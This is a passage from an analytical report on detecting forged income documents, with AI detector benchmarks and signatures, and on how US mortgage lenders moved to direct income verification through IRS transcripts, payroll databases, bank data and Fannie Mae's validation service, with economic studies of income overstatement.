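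Claude's advantage came from checking the arithmetic. Image models tend to draw numbers as shapes without calculating anything, and Claude reported a wrong sum on 97.2% of the fakes. Zhang, Ren and colleagues estimated that if forgers fixed the sums, Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are right, would fall from 0.975 to 0.918. That is not far above the 0.862 it would get by calling every receipt fake, since three-quarters of the collection was fake. The estimate also assumes that Claude could still use other mistakes, such as merchants located in "Anytown, USA", which a forger could fix as easily as the sums.

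Learned detectors do worse on documents than on ordinary photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same generators on photographs of documents and of everyday scenes, and set each detector to flag 5% of genuine images. The best of six detectors caught 72.7% of the fake scenes but 59.4% of the fake documents. Detectors did better on dense text than on blank paper, which contains few traces.

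The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio from the theory above, where 1 means that a pass provides no evidence.

| Checker | Fakes tested | Fakes caught | Genuine flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (Zhang, Ren and colleagues) | Receipts by GPT-4o | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same study) | Same | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.20 |
| 30 people (same study) | Same | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.26 |
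| Grok 4 (same study) | Same | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.01 |
| Best learned detector (Fu and colleagues) | Documents, several generators | 59.4% | 5% | 0.43 |
| 136 people (Tan and colleagues) | Photographs, six generators | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.54 |
| Average of four AI models (same study) | Same | 44.1% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 136 people (same study) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 48.5% | 35.8% | 0.80 |
| Average of four AI models (same study) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 5.9% | 0% | 0.94 |

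If 5% of incoming receipts were fake, about 0.2% of those that passed the Claude model would be fake. The figure would be about 4% at the ratio for people judging receipts made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, only slightly below the 5% expected with no check. Grok 4 has the lowest ratio in the table but would be useless to a lender because it rejected nine in ten genuine receipts.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether several models are better than one. Their four models came from three developers but tended to judge the same images correctly, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. All four missed 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. Correlations between people and individual models were only 0.26 to 0.34, so adding a person to a model helps more than adding another model. Still, the majority of the people and the majority of the models were both wrong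 on 15.2% of images.

### Generators the detector has not seen

A detector is usually run on a new generator's output before its developers have seen any. Wu and colleagues ran two forensic detectors on their one-cent edits without retraining them. They report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine document, so guessing would score 0.5. TruFor, a general image-forgery detector, fell from 0.96 on a standard test to 0.751 on the edits. DocTamper, a detector trained on documents, fell from 0.98 to 0.563. GPT-4o scored 0.509, even though some edits were absurd, such as one that changed the years on a form from "2019/2020" to "2319/2920".

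Fu and colleagues tested a wider range of fakes, 27,000 from 13 generation methods, with an equal number of genuine documents in each test. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2% accuracy. It got 99.5% right when the fakes came from Seedream 4.5 and 51.2% when they came from GPT-Image-2. Accuracy was even lower on documents that began as electronic files, as most bank statements now do. On fakes made with one editing tool, the same detector's accuracy fell from 81.8% for photographed documents to 39.1% for electronic ones, which is worse than guessing.

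Better training improves detection. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on genuine documents and copies reconstructed by an old image model, and had it examine the densest text on the page. It averaged 85.3%, and scored 83.9% on GPT-Image-2, although its training data included none of that generator's images. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy for another new detector on GPT-Image-2 images. At least some of the latest fakes therefore contain detectable traces. But Fu and colleagues' detector scored only 60.6% on edits by Google's Nano-Banana-2, and 50.0% when that tool edited electronic documents, so a lender can't know in advance how well a detector will work on a given payslip.

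### The case for inspecting anyway

Inspection costs little, needs nobody's cooperation, and works on any file, including a self-employed applicant's. A check that misses most fakes can still be worth running if it rarely flags honest people's documents. The four models in Tan and colleagues' study flagged none of the 200 genuine photographs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. For the two generators whose fakes were easiest to spot, the models caught an average of 86.4% of one's fakes and 97.6% of the other's.

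Many forgers are careless or use old methods. Burke and Burke report that Inscribe flagged about 6% of the documents it processed in 2025, and that wholly AI-made documents were less than 5% of the fraud it detected. In mid-2026, fakes built from templates were still two to three times as common as wholly AI-made ones. These are a vendor's figures, and a flag doesn't confirm a forgery. The figures also cover only the fakes that Inscribe caught, so if the best AI fakes got through, the AI share would look smaller than it is. Inscribe considers genuine documents edited with AI the greater risk, but says it can't yet measure how many there are.

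Some practitioners are unworried. In November 2025, ICAEW quoted one who had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people fooled by a receipt don't usually find out. In American Banker's *'This is an arms race'*, the chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank said the bank had seen no huge spike in AI fakes. Bankwell checks metadata and formatting, compares the identity with the device and transaction history, and has people review anything that seems off. Bankwell has better grounds for its view than the practitioner ICAEW quoted, because much of the evidence it checks comes from outside the document.

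Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models copied the look of identity papers but not their structural and forensic details, and concluded that people may be overestimating the risk. That conclusion may well be right for passports, which governments design to resist copying, but it may not hold for payslips, which few employers design that way.

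Richard Atkinson, Experian's head of fraud for Australia and New Zealand, took the opposing view, telling Tchetchenian that catching fakes by manual review is "nearing on impossible". He linked the change to the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro the previous November. People caught pictures from that tool, also called Gemini-3-Pro-Image, 48.5% of the time, so the experiments support him on manual review of its output. They don't establish how many borrowers use it.

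Inscribe has moved towards his view. In January 2026, Burke and Burke wrote that many AI-made documents were unconvincing under close inspection. By July the company had withdrawn this claim, saying that the old signs, such as purchases rounded to the dollar and a payee called "groceries", had mostly gone, and that spotting a fake now took an experienced investigator and a tool. Inscribe sells such a tool, but it was also correcting its own published claim.

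Inspection therefore still makes sense as a quick first filter. But the evidence doesn't support treating a document as verified once it passes, especially when the applicant has a strong reason to lie and could have used a recent tool.

### Documents signed by their issuer

A digital signature lets a lender test where a document came from without judging its appearance or calling the issuer. It works like this:

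1. The bank creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. When the bank issues a statement, its software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The lender's software computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

If anyone changes a digit in the signed contents, the hash changes and the test fails. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, however good their image tools are. The applicant can deliver the statement herself and it still serves as an independent source, because she can't alter it undetected, although she chooses which statements to hand over.

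The lender also has to know that the public key belongs to the bank. A forger can create a key pair under a similar name and sign a fake with it, and the signature will pass verification. Lenders therefore rely on certificates, in which a trusted authority vouches for who owns a key. The signed file also has to arrive intact, because a printout or screenshot loses the signature.

Signatures do little to expose forgeries where issuers don't use them. If most employers send unsigned payslips, a lender has to accept them, and a forger will submit an unsigned fake. A missing signature is suspicious only when the lender knows that the issuer signs everything.

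Image files have a similar problem. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attach a signed record of a file's origin, and Google's SynthID hides a watermark in AI-made images. Tan and colleagues point out that not every commercial generator takes part, and that people can run open models that add no mark. Someone can also remove a watermark by having a second model lightly repaint the image. A camera that signs every photograph will also put a valid signature on a photograph of a forged payslip.

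A signature establishes that the issuer produced the file, but it doesn't make the contents true. Payroll software will sign whatever salary the employer types in. In Fannie Mae's case of the janitor whose sister's company confirmed his employment, the company could have put a valid signature on the form listing his salary as $306,000.

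## How American mortgage lending moved from documents to direct data

American employers seldom sign payslips in a way that a lender can check, so mortgage lenders who want better evidence have to get the figures directly from the employer, the tax authority or the bank. Lenders wrote to employers for decades, then switched to borrowers' documents because these were faster, and during the housing boom they often checked nothing. A federal law then made them verify income again, and Fannie Mae later gave them a financial reason to return to checking it at the source.

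### Payslips and stated income

Fannie Mae's paper employment form takes payroll staff time to fill in, so lenders came to accept recent payslips and W-2 forms, the yearly wage statements that employers issue, instead. They usually also phoned the employer to confirm that the borrower still worked there. The industry called this alternative documentation. It was quicker for everyone, but lenders now received the pay figures through the borrower.

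With a stated-income loan, the lender used the income figure on the application without verifying it. These loans began as a small product for self-employed people with good credit and large down payments. Their tax returns often showed less income, after business deductions, than they had available for a mortgage. The lender charged a higher interest rate because the income was unverified. Underwriters were still supposed to inspect the figure by asking whether it was plausible for the borrower's occupation, but they had no document to examine.

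In the early 2000s, lenders offered the same terms to ordinary wage earners, even though an employer could easily have confirmed their pay. They probably did so because they sold most of these loans soon after making them, and rising house prices let struggling borrowers refinance or sell. For a few years, a false income cost the lender little, and checking it could only lose the sale. Many lenders had borrowers sign a form authorising the tax authority to release their records, then never sent it in. Some brokers and loan officers, who were paid only if the loan closed, wrote in the false income themselves. A company that buys mortgages therefore has to check the lender as well as the borrower.

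### The ability-to-repay rule

In July 2008 the Federal Reserve ordered lenders to verify income on higher-priced mortgages, starting in October 2009. Congress extended the requirement to most home loans in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose ability-to-repay rule took effect in January 2014.

Under the rule, a lender must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay. It must consider eight factors, including her income or assets, her employment and her other debts, and verify what it relies on with "reasonably reliable third-party records". Someone other than the borrower, the lender or the broker must have prepared or reviewed these records. The lender can confirm employment by phone if it keeps a note of the call.

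A borrower can sue over a violation within three years. She can also raise the violation as a defence against a later foreclosure, even if the lender has sold the loan, so companies that buy loans have reason to care about the proof too.

The rule ended stated-income lending for most home loans, but it didn't require lenders to get records directly from their source. Acceptable records include payslips, W-2 forms and bank statements, and the borrower may supply them. The rule deals mainly with who wrote the record and much less with how it reached the lender. A payslip that the borrower forged isn't a third-party record, but a lender who only inspects it may never find out.

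### Tax transcripts

To get tax records directly, the lender has the borrower sign Form 4506-C, which names the years and the type of record wanted. The lender, or a vendor working for it, submits the form to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) through the Income Verification Express Service. The IRS must receive the form within 120 days of the signature. It then sends a transcript directly to the company that submitted the form.

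A wage transcript lists what employers reported paying. A return transcript lists most lines of the tax return as the borrower filed it, so for a self-employed person it is largely their own account of their income. It is still useful because a borrower who wants to overstate income to a lender has an incentive to understate it to the IRS. A carpenter who made $50,000 and wants a lender to see $90,000 would have to report the extra $40,000 to the IRS and pay thousands of dollars in tax on it. He might think a house was worth that, but it is far more than he would spend on forging a return, which costs almost nothing.

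Transcripts are often out of date. Someone who applies in March may not have filed a return for the previous year, so the latest transcript shows income from the year before that. It also can't show whether she still has the job that paid that income.

### Payroll databases

The Work Number is a commercial database of employment and pay records that the credit bureau Equifax has owned since 2007. According to Equifax's *Intelligence Embedded in Your Workflows*, employers and payroll companies send it data every pay cycle, and more than 4.88 million employers contribute directly. A lender approved by Equifax and with a legally permitted purpose typically needs only an applicant's Social Security number to get her job title, dates of employment and pay history immediately, so the employer's staff take fewer calls. These figures come from Equifax, which sells the service, and the number of employers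 doesn't show what share of borrowers the database covers.

With the paper form, an accomplice at the employer has to lie only once, as the company owned by the janitor's sister did. To put his false salary into a payroll database, the company would have had to report it every pay period, presumably starting well before the loan application, and might have owed payroll tax on it. A family could still do that, but it would take more money and planning.

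The database holds a copy of the employer's records, so it can lag behind them. Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) mentions employer disclaimers that a worker's status may stay "active" for some time after she has left. Fannie Mae's software searches the disclaimers for certain wording and does not validate employment if it finds any.

Equifax treats a signature on the loan application as consent. People can see who has requested their records in the past 24 months, dispute errors and freeze access. These rights also affect how independent the data is of the borrower. She can't alter what the database sends, but she can block it by freezing access, and Fannie Mae's software won't use a record while a dispute is active. A lender that can't use the record may go back to asking for payslips.

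### Bank data

In the early years of digital verification, borrowers gave vendors access to their bank records by typing in their passwords. Fannie Mae's *Unleashing the Full Potential of the DU® Validation Service*, a promotional white paper from about 2018, reported that borrowers were increasingly willing to do this. Many banks now offer a dedicated connection instead, where borrowers approve the request at their own bank and the vendor never holds their passwords.

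Whether banks must provide this access, and whether they can charge for it, was still unsettled in late 2026. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule to implement it. According to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*, the rule would have made many financial institutions share a consumer's data, at her request and for free, with her and with companies she authorised. Bank trade groups sued the day the rule was issued.

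The CFPB, under new leadership, began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* records that a federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates on October 29, 2025. The court also barred the bureau from enforcing the rule in the meantime. The National Law Review reported two of the court's reasons: the ban on fees lacked clear support in the statute, and the fixed deadlines depended on industry standards that didn't exist yet. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice", and the first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect.

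In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review. The bureau hadn't published the text, but Consumer Finance Monitor expected fees to be among the most closely watched issues (*CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). PYMNTS relayed a law firm's report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests (*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center of Section*, 2026). The proposal was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, but reviews can take longer. A federal appeals court has paused the appeals in the Kentucky case until the CFPB finishes, and two bills in the New York legislature would ban the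 fees in that state.

Lenders can use bank data in the meantime because banks and data companies have made their own agreements. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that JPMorgan Chase demanded fees that financial technology firms said could put some of them out of business. The bank later reached deals with Plaid, the largest company that collects bank data for others, and with similar firms. A mortgage lender needs only a few reports for each loan, so it could probably absorb a fee that would ruin a budgeting app that refreshes balances every day. A bank refusing access altogether would be a bigger problem for the lender, since the CFPB currently has no federal rule it can enforce to prevent that.

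### Fannie Mae's validation service

Fannie Mae began validating income from direct data on October 24, 2016. By December 12, when it announced the wider service, it was also validating assets and employment (Fannie Mae, 2016). The service works through Desktop Underwriter, the program where lenders submit applications to find out whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan. Fannie Mae said that gathering data directly from employers and financial institutions lowers the risk of fraud, but it gave no figures.

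For income, the process has six steps:

1. The borrower consents, and the lender orders a report from a vendor that Fannie Mae has approved.
2. The lender reads the report, sorts out any discrepancies with the borrower and works out her income.
3. The lender enters that figure in Desktop Underwriter, usually with the vendor's name and the report's reference number.
4. Desktop Underwriter uses the number to fetch its own duplicate of the report from the vendor.
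5. It calculates the income from the duplicate and compares the result with the lender's figure, allowing a small tolerance.
6. It tells the lender whether it has validated the income, which documents it still needs, and the date by which the loan must close.

The duplicate report protects Fannie Mae against tampering by the lender. A loan officer who wants the commission could edit the lender's copy, just as a borrower could edit a payslip. But the lender supplies only a reference number and a figure to be tested. Desktop Underwriter gets the report from the vendor, so changes to the lender's copy don't affect the comparison.

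The recalculation catches mistakes a lender might make in reading an unaltered report, such as treating a single bonus as regular pay. Desktop Underwriter is stricter than Fannie Mae's ordinary rules on some of these points. It requires 24 months of history to validate commission income, although the *Selling Guide* sometimes accepts 12. It also excludes any pay that a report labels "other", because the label doesn't show what the money was for.

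Lenders keep some influence over the check. They choose the vendor and pay for the report, so vendors have a commercial reason to please them. Fannie Mae tries to limit this by approving vendors itself, and in 2016 it required a risk review, tests of data accuracy and a pilot phase. With most vendors, lenders also choose which loans to check, because the service runs only if they enter a vendor and a reference number. Lenders registered for the automated link to The Work Number don't have that choice, since Desktop Underwriter looks for a record on every application they submit.

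If a lender cites two reports on the same job, Fannie Mae's software uses the one that fully validates the income and allows the most time to close the loan. The lender has to resolve any conflict between the reports. A lender may also correct an employer's name to match the report, for example by changing "Fannie Mae" to "Federal National Mortgage Association", but only if both names refer to the same employer. The software can check that the names match, but it relies on the lender to confirm that the employer is the same.

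### One borrower's application

The applicant who says she earns $6,000 a month might be counting $5,500 in base pay and $500 in overtime. Her debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,400 a month, or 40% of her income. On March 2 the lender orders a payroll report, which shows the same base pay and overtime. She then mentions that she has just moved to a position with the same base pay but no overtime.

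The report correctly shows what she has earned but overstates what she will earn. Under Fannie Mae's instructions, the lender must enter only the $5,500. Her debts now take 43.6% of her income, and Desktop Underwriter validates the lower figure. If the lender had said nothing and entered $6,000, the software might well have validated that too, because its copy of the report includes the same overtime.

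Desktop Underwriter validates her employment from a payroll report, and the validation lasts ten days, until March 12. The seller then delays the sale, and closing moves to April 10. On April 3 the lender orders a new employment report and resubmits the application, which extends the deadline to April 13. If Desktop Underwriter could no longer confirm that she worked there, it would also withdraw its validation of her income.

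Now suppose she earns $4,000 and has sent payslips showing $6,000. The payroll report shows $4,000, and her debt payments would take 60% of that, above the 50% limit that Desktop Underwriter generally applies. The loan officer changes the 4 to a 6 on the lender's copy of the report and enters $6,000. Desktop Underwriter fetches the duplicate report, calculates $4,000 and doesn't validate the income.

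When validation fails, Desktop Underwriter doesn't reject the application but lists the documents the lender needs to support the income under the ordinary rules, which may include payslips. This lender already has a report that contradicts her payslips, so it must investigate. But if she applies to a second lender that never orders a report, that lender may see only the payslips. The service therefore protects Fannie Mae best when every lender orders a report, which Fannie Mae doesn't require.

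### Inferring income from bank deposits

Lenders can also opt in to a newer method that uses only a report on the borrower's bank accounts. They already order these reports to confirm that she has the money for the purchase. If the report covers at least 12 months, Desktop Underwriter looks for recurring direct deposits from the employer named in the application and calculates an income from them. If she changed jobs during the year, it can combine deposits from both employers, provided the application lists the earlier one.

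The method covers wages, bonuses, overtime, commission and military pay, as well as regular payments such as pensions, Social Security and child support, but not self-employment income. Once a lender opts in, the software tries the method on every application with a bank report attached, so the lender can't choose which of those applications to use it on.

Bank deposits usually show pay after tax and deductions, while applicants state their pay before tax, so Desktop Underwriter has to calculate pre-tax pay from the deposits. Fannie Mae publishes the detailed rules only to registered users, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the calculation is. If the result is too low to support the stated income, the software may still confirm that the applicant has the job.

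Deposits are strong evidence that money arrived, but weaker evidence of why. The bank may know that a company sent the borrower $4,500 a month without knowing whether her brother owns the company or whether she sent the money back each time. The 12-month minimum means this scheme takes a year and much more effort than forging one statement, but it is still possible.

These validations also expire. The report can be no more than 45 days old when the lender opens the application in Desktop Underwriter. Validation of income, which tends to change slowly, then lasts four months from the report's date. Validation of a civilian job, which can end suddenly, lasts only 15 days, or until the next expected payday if that is later. For a borrower paid on the 28th of each month, a report dated March 2 validates her income until July 2 and her employment until March 28.

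To extend the employment date, the lender can order a short supplementary report listing recent recurring deposits. Some versions deliberately leave out amounts and balances, and Fannie Mae explains that the lender then doesn't have to consider the report when verifying income or assets. Leaving them out protects some of the borrower's privacy and saves the lender some work, but it also means the lender can't tell from the report if the borrower's pay has just fallen by half.

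### Why lenders use the service

Fannie Mae doesn't charge for validation, but vendors charge for reports, and lenders could already use the borrower's payslips for less. In return, lenders gain protection from having to buy loans back. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae makes guarantees, called representations and warranties, that the information about the loan is true. If Fannie Mae later finds a significant defect, such as an overstated income, it can make the lender repurchase the loan. A lender that buys back a $300,000 loan on a house that would now sell for $220,000 loses about $80,000, before legal costs.

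Fannie Mae's *A2-2-04, Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), a section of its *Selling Guide*, lists the lender guarantees that Fannie Mae does not enforce when a loan's income, employment or assets have been validated. For income, these guarantees cover the lender's calculation and the integrity of the data in the vendor's report. For employment, the guarantee is that the borrower still had the job at closing, and for assets, that the borrower had enough money. To get this relief, the lender must follow every instruction from Desktop Underwriter and close the loan by the stated date.

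The same section offers much less protection to lenders who use Income Calculator, a tool that calculates income from information the lender enters. Fannie Mae doesn't hold the lender responsible for errors in the tool's arithmetic, but the information has to be accurate. If the figures on a payslip were forged, the lender may still have to buy back the loan, even if the tool calculated the income correctly. Fannie Mae accepts the risk of false data only when it got the data directly from the vendor.

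The waiver also depends on what the lender knew. If the loan file or the report contains conflicting information, the lender must investigate. It loses the waiver if the investigation would have changed what it entered, even if Desktop Underwriter validated the figure. In the example above, a lender that knew about the lost overtime and still entered $6,000 would be liable for the income. If the borrower never mentioned her new position and nothing in the file suggested it, the lender would probably keep the waiver and Fannie Mae would bear the loss.

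This gives a lender that wants to keep its protection a reason to collect fewer documents. Fannie Mae says lenders may still collect payslips to resolve concerns, but each extra document might contradict the report and create a duty to investigate. The deposit-based method increases the imbalance, because Desktop Underwriter examines at least 12 months of transactions, while the lender has to review only 30 or 60 days of them and retain access to the rest.

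Validation doesn't release the lender from every liability. The ability-to-repay rule still applies, and Fannie Mae gives no assurance that a validated loan satisfies it. Some guarantees last for the life of the loan. Fannie Mae's waiver also doesn't bind the mortgage insurer on a loan with less than 20% down. If the insurer cancels its cover over a false income, the lender may face a repurchase demand.

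Lenders evidently valued the protection. According to the white paper from about 2018, more than 1,000 lenders had used some part of Day 1 Certainty, the package that includes validation. One of them had cut its capital reserves by 25% as a result, and some shortened the loan process by 6 to 20 days. In 2017, lenders delivered more than $300 billion in loans that used at least one feature of the package. But the package also included appraisal waivers, which don't involve income, so the total doesn't show how many incomes Fannie Mae validated.

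Validation also removed a second check of the income. Lenders recheck a sample of their loans for quality after closing, but they no longer have to recalculate validated income or verify the data again. This saves money if the report is right, but it makes the lender's own reviewers less likely to notice an error. Fannie Mae still reviews some of the loans it buys and runs a mailbox where lenders can report vendor data that doesn't make sense. It has good reason to read the messages, because it will bear most of the losses if a vendor repeats the same error across thousands of validated loans.

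## What loan data show about false income and direct verification

Economists later compared borrowers' stated incomes with tax and survey data, a check that many lenders had skipped during the housing boom. The economists compared figures for whole neighbourhoods or groups of borrowers, and found large overstatements where lenders had checked little or nothing. There is much less evidence on whether direct data work better than payslips.

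### Stated income and taxed income

In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi compared growth in the income that home buyers stated on mortgage applications, which lenders report to the government, with growth in the average income that all residents reported to the IRS. They did this for each of 3,014 US zip codes from 2002 to 2005. Stated income grew faster, by an average of two percentage points a year. In 18 zip codes that a fraud-detection company listed among the worst for mortgage fraud in 2010, the gap was more than ten points.

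A change in who was buying homes can't explain the gap. Well-paid buyers moving into a poor neighbourhood would make stated income rise faster than residents' taxed income without anyone lying, but a similar gap appears when both figures describe buyers. Between 2000 and 2005, recent buyers' income after inflation fell by more than 0.5% a year in a government survey, while buyers' income on mortgage applications rose by 3.7% a year.

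Mian and Sufi also looked for signs that richer people had moved in. Before the boom, income later grew faster in zip codes where buyers stated more income than residents earned, but during the boom it grew more slowly in such places. New arrivals didn't have better credit scores than existing residents. Stated income stopped tracking taxed income only where many of the loans were bought by investors other than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers. These other investors accepted many loans with little documentation.

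The zip codes with the largest gaps also had more defaults and weaker wage growth after 2005. This is less convincing evidence of fraud, since a neighbourhood that borrowed heavily would probably have suffered in the crash whatever its buyers had earned.

Two other economists, Blackburn and Vermilyea, matched buyers in a different survey with their mortgage applications. They estimated that incomes on applications from 2005 and 2006 were overstated by 15% to 20% on average, according to Mian and Sufi. At that rate, an applicant claiming $6,000 a month would have earned about $5,000 to $5,200.

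### The dispute over who borrowed

Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), in *Loan originations and defaults in the mortgage crisis*, argued that lending had grown for borrowers at every level of income and credit score. They blamed the crisis on a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Mian and Sufi thought lenders had mainly become more willing to lend to people they used to turn down, and objected that Adelino and colleagues had used the incomes on mortgage applications. If a low earner claims a high income, the loan gets counted as one to a high earner.

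Adelino and colleagues replied in a second paper, *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis: Further Evidence*, that overstated income "does not drive any of our results". They had found that lending rose with stated income just as strongly where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought most of the loans, and in years outside the boom. Mian and Sufi answered that applications were mostly accurate in those places and years. A link between lending and income is expected there and doesn't show that stated incomes were accurate elsewhere.

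Adelino and colleagues also reported that mortgage size rose with income growth, whichever measure of income they used. Mian and Sufi traced this result to how Adelino and colleagues had counted loans. A buyer who took out a first mortgage of $100,000 and a second of $20,000 appeared in the data as two mortgages averaging $60,000. When Mian and Sufi added each buyer's first and second mortgages together, the link between mortgage size and growth in taxed income turned slightly negative.

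Mian and Sufi make the stronger argument about the data, although that doesn't settle what caused the boom. They say Adelino and colleagues accepted that overstated income was common and disputed only whether it affected their findings. Lenders had filled the government's dataset with whatever incomes borrowers and brokers put on the application, even though it looked like a record of actual incomes.

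### Borrowers who documented less

In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied all 721,767 loans that one large bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, for which the bank asked for less proof of the borrower's finances or none. Among loans that came through brokers, low-documentation borrowers were 7.7 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments than fully documented ones. The information in the borrowers' files did not explain the difference, because the two groups looked equally good on paper.

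One pattern suggested why. Fully documented borrowers with higher incomes fell behind less often, but low-documentation borrowers who stated higher incomes fell behind more often, after adjusting for other differences.

The bank had no record of what low-documentation borrowers actually earned, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it. They took about 138,500 fully documented borrowers, excluding the self-employed, and worked out how income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, year, and local income and unemployment. They then used the same formula to predict the low-documentation borrowers' incomes. Stated incomes exceeded the predictions by an average of 28.7% and a median of 20.0%.

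This estimate assumes that low-documentation borrowers didn't actually earn more, on average, than similar people who documented their income. Jiang and colleagues argue that people with high incomes would usually want to prove them, because proof brought better terms. The true exaggeration was larger than 28.7% if low-documentation borrowers earned less than similar people, and smaller if many of them had good incomes that were hard to prove, such as cash from a second job.

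Borrowers who seemed to exaggerate their income more fell behind on payments more often. Among brokers' loans, borrowers whose estimated exaggeration was one standard deviation higher were 4.0 percentage points more likely to fall behind. Comparing only loans on the same terms reduced this difference to 1.4 points, mostly because higher stated incomes had let people borrow more. But among fully documented borrowers, those who earned more than the formula predicted missed slightly fewer payments, as one would expect of real income.

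Bocian and Ernst, commenting on an early draft, wanted the analysis to account for house price changes in each metropolitan area. Their concern is reasonable because low-documentation loans were more common in booming neighbourhoods, where prices may have had further to fall. The published version measured price changes by state, which would miss differences between cities. The objection affects the link with missed payments but not the 28.7%. However, that figure comes from a single bank that specialised in low-documentation loans, which made up only 20% of a broader national database.

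### Claims that cluster at a threshold

Garmaise's *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015) found signs of false claims without using a separate record of what borrowers owned. Significantly more borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it, whereas true totals should fall on both sides about equally often. Borrowers who reported assets above one of those round numbers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their loans, compared with an average rate of 20%. The increase was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets.

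Garmaise was in effect inspecting many files at once, and like inspection generally, his method can't distinguish a borrower with $48,000 who claims $50,500 from one who really has $50,500. Borrowers who invent savings may also hide other problems, so the missing savings may not have caused the missed payments.

In *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts*, Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2024) found similar clustering among insolvent Canadians, who gain by looking poorer. A 2009 reform required debtors with at least $200 a month left after allowed expenses to repay $1,200 more in total. Mikhed and colleagues attribute 7.9% of the filings just below that cutoff to manipulation. Some of these debtors may simply have worked less, but as a group they were less likely to default on their repayment plans, which suggests they had money they hadn't reported. Creditors were more likely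 to reject these filings only when something else in the file looked inconsistent, such as valuable assets alongside a low income.

### From an inflated group to a false claim

Mian and Sufi's comparison with tax data checked reported incomes against an independent source, but in bulk and years after the loans closed. Such a check can show that a group of claims is inflated, but not which ones are false. Suppose ten buyers each earn $5,000 a month, but the incomes on their applications average $6,000. All ten may have added $1,000, or nine may have told the truth while the tenth claimed $15,000.

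Jiang and colleagues' formula can't identify which borrowers lied either. It explains only 6.9% of the variation in documented incomes, which is enough to estimate the average for a very large group but almost useless for estimating one person's income. *Taking the Lie Out of Liar Loans* (2009) simulated a lender that rejected stated-income applications when overstatement seemed likely, and calculated how many defaults this might have avoided. But such a lender would also reject honest applicants whose incomes are unusually high for their circumstances. Group estimates are better suited to deciding whose records to request.

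Requesting borrowers' tax documents would have exposed many inflated incomes. Mian and Sufi cite a legal complaint against the lender Countrywide that describes a review of 100 stated-income loans. The reviewers compared each stated income with the borrower's tax documents and found that almost 60% were inflated by more than half. A hundred loans can't represent the whole market, but a lender could have made the same comparison before lending.

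### Fannie Mae's 33% figure

None of these studies compares direct verification with reviewing documents that borrowers supply. Even fully documented loans at the time often relied on payslips and W-2 forms from the borrower, so the studies mostly show what happened when lenders didn't ask for even those.

Fannie Mae reports on its promotional web page, *DU Validation Service*, that loans with at least one digitally validated component (income, employment or assets) are 33% less likely to produce defects. It attributes the figure to internal reporting data and doesn't explain the calculation. Validated loans differ from other loans in ways that also affect defects, so without knowing the method, readers can't treat the 33% as the effect of validation.

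Salaried borrowers with one employer and one bank account are the easiest to validate, and their files are less likely to contain errors even without validation. Suppose that 1% of simple files like these and 2% of complicated ones have a defect, whether or not anyone validates them. If 80% of validated loans and 20% of the others are simple, the defect rates will be 1.2% for validated loans and 1.8% for the rest. Validated loans would then be 33% less likely to have a defect, even though validation had no effect.

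Validation also sorts the loans, since a loan that fails it can still go ahead with other documents. If Fannie Mae counts only successful validations, loans with claims that a payroll report contradicted end up in the comparison group and make it look worse. The difference between the groups would then show that the service can detect problems, but not that it reduced the number of bad loans.

Reviewers may also find fewer defects in validated loans because they check them less thoroughly. Lenders can skip rechecking validated income after closing, so reviewers could miss an error in a vendor's report that they would catch on a payslip.

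Other biases could make the published figure too low. Some lenders may order reports mainly for borrowers they doubt, which would make validated loans look worse. The 33% also seems to cover all defects, including bad appraisals, which payroll reports can't prevent, so the effect on income errors alone might be larger. The true effect could be well above or well below the published figure.

### A better comparison, from car loans

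Direct verification is easier to evaluate when it becomes available to some borrowers for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Chan, Hamdi and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Verified Employment Data for Consumer Lending*, found such a case in car loans. When an employer joins Equifax's database, which individual applicants don't decide, lenders can immediately confirm the jobs and pay of everyone who works there.

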